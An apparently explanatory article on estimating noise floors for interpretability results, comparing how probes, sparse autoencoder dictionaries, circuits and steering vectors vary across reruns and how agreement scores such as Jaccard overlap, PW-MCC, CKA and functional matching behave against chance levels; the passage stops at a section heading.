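# Measuring run-to-run agreement of interpretability results as a noise floor

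## Probes, dictionaries, circuits and steering vectors, and what changes when they are rerun

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can't read these numbers directly, so they fit something simpler to them, such as a classifier, a list of directions or a diagram of connections. Starting the fitting from different random numbers, or using a different sample of text, produces a somewhat different result.

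The spread of results among repeated fittings is a noise floor. A finding smaller than the floor could be an accident of the one fitting that produced it. Researchers often don't measure this floor. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that papers on circuits seldom report any estimate of uncertainty.

### Four learned objects

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher labels texts by whether the concept is present (for example, whether a review is positive), records the model's activations on them at some layer, and fits the classifier to predict the labels from the activations, often by logistic regression. If the classifier is linear, its weights form a direction in activation space, and researchers usually claim that the model represents the concept along that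 direction. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a broad review of the field, that a probe detects only correlation and can succeed on activations that play no part in the model's output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activations. Its first layer turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer adds up the directions that belong to the nonzero entries to approximate the original vector. Each direction together with its activation is a feature, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few are active at once. Researchers name the features by reading the texts that activate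 them most, and they hope to show that the features are the units the model computes with.

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. For example, a good model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit for this behaviour, researchers write many such prompts and a corrupted version of each. They run the model on the clean prompt, swap one component's activation for its value under the corrupted prompt, and measure how much the output changes. Averaging over prompts gives each connection a score, and the highest-scoring connections make up the circuit. Doing the swap for every connection takes a lot of compute, so most work on larger models approximates it with gradients.

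Steering vectors are the easiest to compute. Average the activations on examples that show a behaviour, average them on examples that don't, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{s} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{-}$$

Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{s}$ to the activations while the model generates text should push the text towards the behaviour. If it does, the researcher claims that the direction controls the behaviour. A probe trained on the same activations gives another direction for the same concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a logistic-regression probe optimises its direction for classifying all the training examples.

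### What can vary

A run is one complete fitting. A rerun repeats the fitting with at least one random choice changed, and the seed is the number that fixes the random choices.

For an SAE, the seed typically sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Both matter because the training problem has many good solutions, and changing either can lead to a different one. A steering vector has no starting weights. It is an average of activations, so the same activations give the same vector whatever the seed, and perfect agreement across seeds would be uninformative. Probes are more like steering vectors than like SAEs in this respect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested 148 concepts and found that logistic regression could separate the training examples perfectly for every one, since the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. When the examples can be separated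 perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, so the starting weights should matter little given enough training. But the examples nearest the boundary determine its position, so a new sample can move it.

Reruns of probes, steering vectors and circuits should vary the data. A common way to do this is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets with replacement from the original. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 such datasets and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They also reworded the prompts and varied the method of corrupting them, since a circuit depends on both.

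A noise floor measured on circuits can be badly wrong for the steering vectors built from them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that builds steering vectors from circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Redrawing the contrasting examples changed the circuits considerably. Of the edges found in either of two draws, about 77% appeared in both for toxic text and 58% for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Yet the steering vectors built from those circuits pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector is an average over many features, so it depends little on which particular edges are included.

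Hyperparameters, such as the width of a dictionary or the number of edges to keep, differ from random sources of variation because a researcher chooses them. Méloux and colleagues use "variance" for sensitivity to the data sample and "robustness" for sensitivity to the method's settings and to the way the researcher corrupts the prompts. This distinction is sensible because a circuit that changes when someone redefines what counts as a circuit has a different problem from one that changes by chance. The distinction is less clear when an automated search picks the settings, because the search's results can also vary by chance.

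*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared sources of randomness in ordinary machine learning on five tasks, from image classification to predicting how peptides bind to proteins. It varied one source at a time and held the rest fixed, with 200 runs for each source inside the training procedure. Redrawing the data moved test performance the most. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and changing the data order produced about as much as changing the starting weights. Hyperparameter search, repeated 20 times per method, was on average as noisy as initialization. Many researchers vary only the initialization and think they have covered the noise, but on these tasks they would have missed the larger part of it. The ranking may not carry over to learned objects such as SAEs. An SAE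 usually trains on an enormous supply of activations, so its starting weights could easily matter more than which activations are sampled.

The order of additions can also change a result, because computers round after each one. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a GPU may split a long sum across thousands of lanes and combine the pieces in a pattern specific to the hardware. A single device will typically produce the same result each time, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two GPU designs may add in different orders.

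Differences in the sixteenth digit grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial parameters led to a vastly different final model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in two runs with the same seed, machine and batches. The runs agreed exactly for five steps and then drifted apart. Later they rebuilt a graph of which SAE features activate together, using the same model and data but a different type of GPU. The graph changed about as much as it did between two fine-tuning runs with different seeds. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same result, and comparing results from two kinds of GPU can add an error as large as the run-to-run variation being studied.

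### Refitting the object or retraining the model

Apart from the runs that trained a model, everything so far concerns the fitting. But a model also comes from a single training run, and a second run would have produced a different model. People often confuse repeating the fitting on the same model with retraining the model, partly because both experiments go by names like "stability across seeds".

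In an object rerun, the model stays fixed and only the learned object is refitted. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) do this for SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimating the probability that a feature similar to a given one appears in an independently trained SAE. The bootstrapped circuits of Méloux and colleagues are also object reruns.

In a model rerun, researchers train the model again and interpret the new copy. In *PolyPythias*, the largest public resource for this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and batch compositions. They fitted new probes for seven linguistic tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment, and found that the representations stayed similar across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM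 Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly reports that, in the smallest of these models, attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same point of training in every seed.

Older results showed less agreement. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers ten times, changing only the seed, and examined which words mattered most to each decision. On average, 40–60% of the most important units differed from one seed to another, even though accuracy usually varied by only a point or two. They asked whether an interpretation describes one trained model or a class of models.

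In an object rerun, both SAEs are fitted to the same model, so disagreement means either that the fitting is noisy or that the activations allow more than one good dictionary. In a model rerun, the model is retrained before the SAE is refitted, so disagreement could also mean that the two models differ. A single overlap figure from a model rerun can't separate these cases without an object rerun, which shows how much disagreement to expect when the model hasn't changed. Agreement in the object rerun is normally also a ceiling for agreement in the model rerun, since dictionaries fitted to two different models are unlikely to agree better than dictionaries fitted to the same one.

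Chen and colleagues take a third approach. They fine-tune the model several times and analyze every copy with the same dictionary, taken from the base model, so refitting the dictionary didn't cause any differences between the copies.

### The noise floor

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, explain the idea of a noise floor with a ruler. Someone who wants to claim that two objects differ in length should first measure one object twice, to find out how small a difference the ruler can detect. They learned the need for this check while fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. After spending weeks comparing training recipes by accuracy, they trained one recipe three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting.

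They were measuring test accuracy, but the same definition applies to a learned object. The noise floor is the spread among reruns that differ only in randomness, and an effect must exceed it to be detectable. Each measurement has its own floor. Across the same three Greek runs, accuracy varied widely while the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The floor is also an estimate, and three runs are too few to estimate it well. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

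The error bars in papers usually show sampling error, which is how far one trained model's score would move if the test contained different questions. For the Greek benchmark of 1,000 questions, it was about ±3.4 points. More questions would shrink the sampling error but not the variation between training runs.

The chance level is the agreement that unrelated objects of the same size and shape would get. If two circuits each keep 50 of the same 100 edges, picked at random, they will share about 25 on average. That is a third of the 75 edges that appear in either circuit, so an overlap of one third is no better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues account for this by scoring agreement between models' answers on a scale where zero means chance. For probes, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a control that replaces the model's activations with random ones. If accuracy drops sharply,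 the probe was relying on information in the activations. Even scores far above chance can't be used to tell two methods apart if the difference between them is smaller than the noise floor.

Usage of the term "noise floor" varies. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses it for a high percentile of the scores that control models get on a test meant for other models. This measure involves no reruns and is closer to a chance level.

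Suppose method A for training SAEs scores 0.71 on some measure of quality and method B scores 0.74, then A is rerun with a new seed and scores 0.75. The two runs of A differ by 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 gap between the methods in the first comparison. If A's second run had come first, A would have looked better. These three runs don't show which method is better, or that the two are equally good. B could be better by 0.03 on average, but it would take more runs of both methods to see it.

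The remaining questions are how to measure the noise floor for a dictionary or a circuit, where a run returns thousands of directions or a graph instead of a single number, and how to interpret a result that falls below it. A feature that does not reappear in a rerun may be an accident of fitting, or it may be one of several equally good descriptions of something the model really does.

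## How agreement between two runs is scored

Two runs of a probe or a steering vector each produce one direction, and the cosine between the two directions is a good enough score. Circuits and dictionaries are harder to compare. The features of a dictionary have no fixed order, so a rerun could find exactly the same features in different positions, and comparing the two lists entry by entry would show almost no agreement. Researchers have several measures that avoid this problem, but the same two runs can score 25% on one and the maximum of 1 on another.

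A small example shows how that happens. Suppose the activations at some layer always lie in a four-dimensional part of a 768-dimensional space. Run A finds four orthogonal features of length one, $a_1$ to $a_4$. Run B finds $a_1$ again, but in place of the other three it finds rotated versions, $b_2$ to $b_4$. The columns of this matrix give B's three features in terms of $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$:

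$$R = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

So $b_2$ is $(2a_2 + 2a_3 - a_4)/3$. The matrix rotates the three features by 60 degrees around the direction $a_2 + a_3 + a_4$, so they stay orthogonal and of length one. If we assume for now that a feature's activation can be negative, both runs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

### Overlap between sets

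Circuits are sets of edges, and the usual score for two sets is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items they share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap ignores the order of the edges and their scores. Ignoring the scores is a weakness, because an edge that accounts for most of the behaviour counts the same as one that was barely included. A near miss doesn't raise the overlap, even if the rerun picked a neighbouring component that does the same job. Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap. If one run returns 20 edges and the other returns those 20 plus 80 more, the overlap is only 0.2, although the second circuit contains the whole of the first.

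Computing Jaccard overlap between two dictionaries requires a rule for when two features count as the same. If the rule is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, runs A and B share one of seven distinct features, for an overlap of 0.14. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 matches all four features in each run and raises the overlap to 1.

### Matching features by their directions

Most scores for dictionaries start from a table of the cosines between each feature in one run and each feature in the other. In the example, $a_1$ has cosine 1 with its copy and 0 with B's other features. The cosines among the remaining features are the entries of $R$, so each of $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ has cosine 2/3 with two of B's features and −1/3 with the third.

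The simplest summary is the mean maximum cosine. For each feature in A, take the highest cosine with any of the $m$ features in B, then average:

$$\text{MMC}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

The example gives (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3)/4 = 0.75. Reordering the features or rescaling them by positive numbers doesn't change the score. But several features in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B. If A contained fifty near-copies of one feature of B, all fifty would get high scores even if the rest of B were entirely different. The score from B to A would be lower in that case, so averaging both directions helps.

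Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, object to the mean maximum cosine for this reason, although one-to-one matching gave the same value for the vast majority of features in their own SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did find collisions when looking up the nearest dictionary entry for many concepts in a production SAE. A handful of entries were the best match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

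Hungarian matching prevents collisions by giving each feature its own partner. The algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that the field should make consistent features a priority, propose the average over this pairing as a standard score, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\sigma(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\sigma(i)}\|}$$

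Here $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. PW-MCC equals 1 exactly when the dictionaries are the same up to reordering and rescaling, including by negative numbers. The absolute value keeps a flipped sign from counting as a disagreement, which is right for a method whose activations can be negative. Activations in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so a feature that pushes text towards formality and one that pushes it away from formality are different features, but PW-MCC would still treat them as a perfect match.

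In the example, PW-MCC is also 0.75, because each feature can be paired with a best match that no other feature needs. But the pairing isn't unique. Matching $a_2$ to $b_2$, $a_3$ to $b_3$ and $a_4$ to $b_4$ gives the same total as matching $a_2$ to $b_4$, $a_3$ to $b_2$ and $a_4$ to $b_3$. A researcher who wanted to transfer the label of $a_2$ to run B would have no reason to choose $b_2$ over $b_4$.

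PW-MCC is an average, so different patterns of agreement can give the same score. It would also be 0.75 if three features had matched exactly and the fourth not at all, or if all four had matched with cosine 0.75. To tell these cases apart, researchers calculate the share of features whose cosine with their partner is above a threshold, usually 0.7. That share is 25% in the example, but it would be 75% if three features had matched exactly and 100% if all four had cosine 0.75.

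The score can depend heavily on the threshold. In the example, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.65 raises the score from 25% to 100%. Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 because the matched cosines in their SAEs formed two clusters, one high and one low, and a cutoff between them is not very arbitrary. Without such a gap, it would be better to report the whole distribution. A cosine of 0.7 is also a fairly loose match, since the angle between the two features is about 46 degrees and only about half of one feature's squared length lies along the other.

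Definitions of a shared feature also differ. An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues require only that the other run contain some feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and their reappearance probability is the share of runs that do. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter definition. They run Hungarian matching once on each kind of vector, and call a feature shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. The cosine threshold is needed because a partner can be the best available in both matchings and still be a poor match, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

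Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, computed several of these scores on the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared in the strict sense. Adding a penalty on large weights lowered the mean maximum cosine from 0.48 to 0.39 and the share with a decoder match to 43%, but raised the strictly shared fraction to 12.5%. Whether the penalty made the runs more alike therefore depends on the score. The strictly shared fraction also depends on whether dead features are counted. The penalty left many features dead, and 22.5% of the live ones were shared.

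### Comparing whole spaces

The scores so far check whether each feature reappears individually. A second family of scores compares the spaces that the features form together. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced to the study of neural networks.

Run the same $n$ inputs through both systems and record the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. Subtract each column's mean. Then compute the dot product between every pair of rows in $X$, which gives an $n \times n$ table of how similar the inputs are to each other in the first system. Do the same for $Y$. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, and with ordinary dot products it simplifies to

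$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The two systems can have different widths, because both tables are $n \times n$.

Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by one number, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unaffected by arbitrary invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, which would make it useless for wide layers.

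In the example, B's feature activations are A's multiplied by a rotation, so CKA is exactly 1. This is correct because the inputs are related to each other in the same way in both runs, but it doesn't show whether run B recovered $a_2$.

CKA is even less informative when researchers apply it to the reconstructions of two SAEs. If both SAEs reconstruct the activations $X$ well, then $\hat{X}_A \approx X$ and $\hat{X}_B \approx X$, so

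$$\text{CKA}(\hat{X}_A, \hat{X}_B) \approx \text{CKA}(X,X) = 1$$

The features no longer affect the calculation, so two dictionaries with no directions in common would get the same result as long as both reconstruct well. Imperfect reconstructions lower the score only a little. Suppose the activations vary equally along ten directions and each SAE misses a different one. Each SAE then captures nine directions, eight of which they share, and CKA is 8/9, or about 0.89. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and SAEs tend to miss those with little variance, so the score is usually even closer to 1.

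Subspace overlap asks whether two groups of features span the same directions. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ hold orthonormal bases for the two spans, each of dimension $r$. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\,\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 when the spans are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal, whichever basis is used for either. Kornblith and colleagues list the same formula as a version of canonical correlation analysis, where it compares the spans of activations instead of feature directions. In the example, the overlap is 1 both for all four features and for the three rotated ones alone. Gerasimov and colleagues' title makes sense under this score, because they found that some features that don't reappear lie inside subspaces that do.

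The groups have to be chosen well. Comparing only $a_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_2$ and $b_3$ gives 0.72, because part of each pair lies along the feature left out. Choosing too large a group is worse. An SAE with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and its rerun will normally both span all 768, so the overlap between the whole dictionaries is 1 whatever the features are.

This example allows negative activations, which ordinary SAEs don't. Run B needs the coefficients 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3 on its three features to reconstruct $a_2$. An ordinary SAE has to replace −1/3 with zero, which loses 1/9 of the squared length, and it still needs two active features where run A needs one. If $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ occurred one at a time in the data, training for sparsity would favour run A. The rotation is harmless only if no particular axes within the three-dimensional space fit the data better than others. A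 high subspace overlap with low matched cosines is consistent with there being no such axes but doesn't prove it.

### What unrelated objects would score

How much agreement a score shows depends on the score expected by chance. For the Jaccard overlap between two random circuits that each keep a fraction $p$ of the edges, the chance level is about $p/(2-p)$. Two random circuits that each keep 20 of 1,000 edges share 20 × 20/1,000 = 0.4 edges on average, out of about 39.6 distinct edges, so their overlap is about 0.01. If each keeps 500 of the 1,000 edges, the overlap is about 0.33. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore about thirty times chance for the small circuits but slightly below chance for the large ones.

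The overlap expected by chance varies from pair to pair. About two thirds of random pairs of 20-edge circuits share no edges. The rest share at least one, and a single shared edge gives an overlap of 0.026, more than double the average. Real circuits also have to connect the input to the output, which makes some edges more likely than others. Random circuits drawn with the same restriction would overlap more than these do.

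The chance level for cosines depends on how many candidates each feature is compared with. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine that is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d = 768$. The mean absolute cosine is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, about 0.029. Matching scores have a higher chance level because they use the best of many cosines. The largest of 16,384 normal draws is about four standard deviations above the mean, so a feature's best match in a random dictionary of that size has a cosine of about 0.14, or 0.15 if the sign doesn't matter. Hungarian matching gives slightly less because two features can't share the same match.

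In 768 dimensions, a threshold of 0.7 is more than nineteen standard deviations above the mean cosine between random directions, so chance should put no features above it. But chance is a serious problem in few dimensions. Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on synthetic data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations, matched the true features with a mean absolute cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. The best match among 16 random directions in 8 dimensions averages 0.68, and one-to-one matching would lower this only somewhat. The standard SAEs' score is therefore probably close to chance, though the TopK score is well above it.

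All of this assumes that the feature directions are spread evenly. If researchers don't subtract the mean activation before fitting, the features of both runs may have a large component along that mean. If half of every feature's squared length lies along it, any two features have a cosine of about 0.5 even when the rest of their components are unrelated, and the best match rises from 0.14 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57. If 70% of the squared length lies along the mean, nearly every feature will have a match above the 0.7 threshold. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, notes that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal SAEs, which are designed to make runs agree, to their initialization and to the metric used to measure stability.

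The safest approach is to measure the chance level instead of deriving it. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) does this for every score it reports by computing the same score on random dictionaries. Its main finding is that when SAEs were trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations, the similarity between decoders from different seeds was within 1.5% of the random level. If chance were 0.145, the trained dictionaries would have scored at most about 0.147. This happened even though reconstruction error appeared to have converged, which many researchers would take as a sign that training was finished.

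Longer training raised decoder agreement first, and agreement in when features activate and what they do rose later. The study also treats scores from pairs of seeds as dependent. Five runs make ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so one odd run lowers four scores. The ten pairs therefore carry less information than ten independent measurements.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap by varying the amount of data. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5 million to 500 million tokens, holding the number of training steps fixed. SAEs trained on little data had reconstruction close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of features strictly matched that SAE with 5 million tokens, and 29% with 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would learn the same features.

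Other common quality tests aren't enough either, because a dictionary can apparently pass them with directions that training hardly moved. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some part stayed random, such as one whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

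Subspace overlap and CKA also have chance levels. Two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $r/d$. In the four-feature example, this is 4/768, or about 0.005, so an overlap of 1 is far above chance. If the model had only four dimensions, any two sets of four linearly independent features would have an overlap of 1.

### How far to trust CKA

The chance level of CKA is higher than many people expect. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for unrelated representations it grows in proportion to $d/n$, the number of dimensions over the number of inputs. For random normal data with widths $p$ and $q$, it works out to roughly

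$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p\,q}{(n+p)(n+q)}}$$

For two layers of width 768, the formula above gives 0.43 with 1,000 inputs and less than 0.01 with 100,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) ran this comparison on random matrices, holding one at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features while the other grew from 10 features to 250,000. Over that range the formula rises from 0.07 to 0.71, even though the matrices are unrelated.

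A corrected version of CKA removes most of this bias but not all of it, because CKA has no unbiased estimator (*Centered Kernel Distance*, 2026). Recording only some of a system's neurons adds another bias, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives a separate correction for it. This second bias matters more in neuroscience than for language models, where researchers can record every neuron.

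Gröger and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any similarity score. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input in $X$ is paired with the wrong input in $Y$, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times (they used 200 shuffles in their tests) and find the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

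for a score whose maximum is 1. If the researcher reports the best score over many pairs of layers, each shuffle must repeat that search, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Correcting for chance can change conclusions. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that models' internal representations converge as the models improve, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. Scores that compare each input's nearest neighbours in the two models still rose with ability after calibration, with a correlation near 0.85. The chance level of these scores is only $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the small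 number of neighbours compared for each input and $n$ is the number of inputs.

CKA between two SAEs' reconstructions needs to be compared with the score for a random dictionary. Shuffling the inputs is not an adequate baseline, because both SAEs reconstruct the same activations and would score far above any shuffled score even if their features did not agree.

CKA has other problems that calibration doesn't fix. The similarity tables contain squared lengths, so inputs with very long activation vectors dominate them. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that if two large sets of representations are identical, moving a single point far enough away in one of them drives CKA close to zero. Dominant inputs can also raise CKA. The paper cites Nguyen and colleagues, who found that a few such inputs caused the high CKA between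 late layers of large networks. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have almost any CKA they chose, with little change in the networks' behaviour.

CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance. Suppose one representation varies along two directions, with variances 10 and 1, and the other has only the first. The second representation lacks 9% of the variance, but CKA is 0.995, even if the model uses the missing direction for something important. Ding and colleagues, cited by Davari and colleagues, removed low-variance components from real networks and found that probes got significantly worse while CKA barely changed.

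Irrelevant additions have the opposite effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong noise in unused dimensions lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated features and unequal scaling among the things that can lower it. This matters for SAE activations because a rerun may split one feature into several near-copies. A low CKA between feature activations could mean only that one run split its strongest features and the other didn't.

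CKA still has uses. Kornblith and colleagues showed that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, where earlier scores failed. With enough inputs and a check for outliers, it is a reasonable way to test whether retraining changed a model's overall geometry, though it is poorly suited to testing whether an SAE's features reappear in a second run.

### Comparing what features do

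Two features can point in the same direction and still activate on different inputs. A stricter test is to intervene on each feature and compare the effects on the model. Cao and colleagues, whom Li cites, match features across the layers of a language model and check each match by substituting one feature for the other. Li tests features across seeds by removing them from the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP.

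Li's procedure takes a feature from one SAE and its Hungarian match from another, trained on the same layer with a different seed. Removing the first feature means subtracting its contribution from the activations and running the rest of the model, which changes the output by some amount $\delta$. Removing the match changes it by $\delta'$. Summed over a set of images, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

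A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Removing nothing at all would give an error of 1.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. The pass rate was 12% in the sixth layer of DINOv2, 41% in the eleventh layer of SigLIP, and 70% in the eleventh layer of DINOv2, where each SAE had half as many features. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among their features, none of 4,608 passed. A pass is therefore strong evidence of a real correspondence, although the pass rate depends on the chosen cutoff of 0.25. In the sixth layer of DINOv2, it would be 7.5% with a cutoff of 0.1 and 16% with a cutoff of 0.5.

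High cosines were necessary but not sufficient. No pair passed in these three settings unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. In the sixth layer of DINOv2, 512 pairs met that condition and 208 of them failed anyway. The same calculation applied to the edited layer itself, before the later layers run, explains why. The error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if two features always activate together and equally strongly, so that $\rho = r = 1$, a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. Passing would take a cosine of 0.875. When Li fitted cosine cutoffs to predict which pairs would pass, the best decoder cutoff was 0.96.

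The formula gives an even worse result for the four-feature example. If the activations vary equally and independently along the four directions, then $c$ and $\rho$ are both 2/3 for the rotated features and $r$ is 1. The error is therefore 10/9, which means that removing $b_2$ is a worse substitute for removing $a_2$ than doing nothing. Only the feature that B reproduced exactly passes. Yet removing all three of B's rotated features has the same effect as removing all three of A's, because each group accounts for the same part of every activation.

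Li also tried replacing a single feature with a combination of several from the other SAE, in case the rerun had split it. This helped very little. In the setting with the most passes, the total rose from 1,790 to at most 1,852, and pairs with low cosines almost never passed. This is evidence against simple splitting but doesn't rule out a rotated subspace. In the example, no weighted combination of the contributions of $b_2$, $b_3$ and $b_4$ can reproduce the contribution of $a_2$ alone. Detecting the rotation would require removing whole groups of features from both SAEs, which Li didn't do.

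Running the later layers for every feature takes a lot of compute. The error at the edited layer takes less, and using it instead led to the wrong verdict on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Not all of these mistakes are noise, because the later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, and it kept failing on images that Li had not used before.

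A functional test also provides little information when a feature has no effect. Bal found that 14% of the matches tested in the production SAE were causally inert. Two inert features would trivially count as agreeing, and calculating the error $\epsilon$ would involve dividing by almost zero. Li avoids this by leaving out features whose removal has a negligible effect on the output.

### Which score answers which question

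The chance levels for cosines are for 16,384 centred features in 768 dimensions. The last column gives the result for the four-feature example, with signed activations.

| Question | Score | Chance level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both runs select the same items? | Jaccard overlap | about $p/(2-p)$ if each keeps a fraction $p$ | 0.14, counting cosines of 0.7 or more as the same feature |
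| Does each feature have something similar in the other run? | Mean maximum cosine | about 0.14 | 0.75 |
| How well do the two dictionaries line up one to one? | PW-MCC | just under 0.15 | 0.75 |
| How many individual features came back? | Share with matched cosine of at least 0.7 | about 0% | 25% |
| Do the inputs stand in the same relations to each other? | Linear CKA | about $d/(n+d)$ for equal widths $d$ and $n$ inputs | 1 |
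| Do two groups of features span the same directions? | Subspace overlap | $r/d$ for $r$ dimensions out of $d$ | 1 |
| Does removing a feature's match have the same effect as removing the feature? | Functional matching | 0% with random decoders, in Li's tests | 25% |

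## Pairs of sparse autoencoders: 30% of features shared, or a mean similarity of 0.80

Two papers from the first half of 2025 repeated SAE training on language models and reported results that seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs fitted to the same model shared only 30% of their features. Song and colleagues found a mean similarity of about 0.80 and argued that the field had become too pessimistic. The gap exists partly because the two teams scored agreement differently and partly because of a real difference in how well each team's SAEs agreed with each other.

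### Same data, new starting weights

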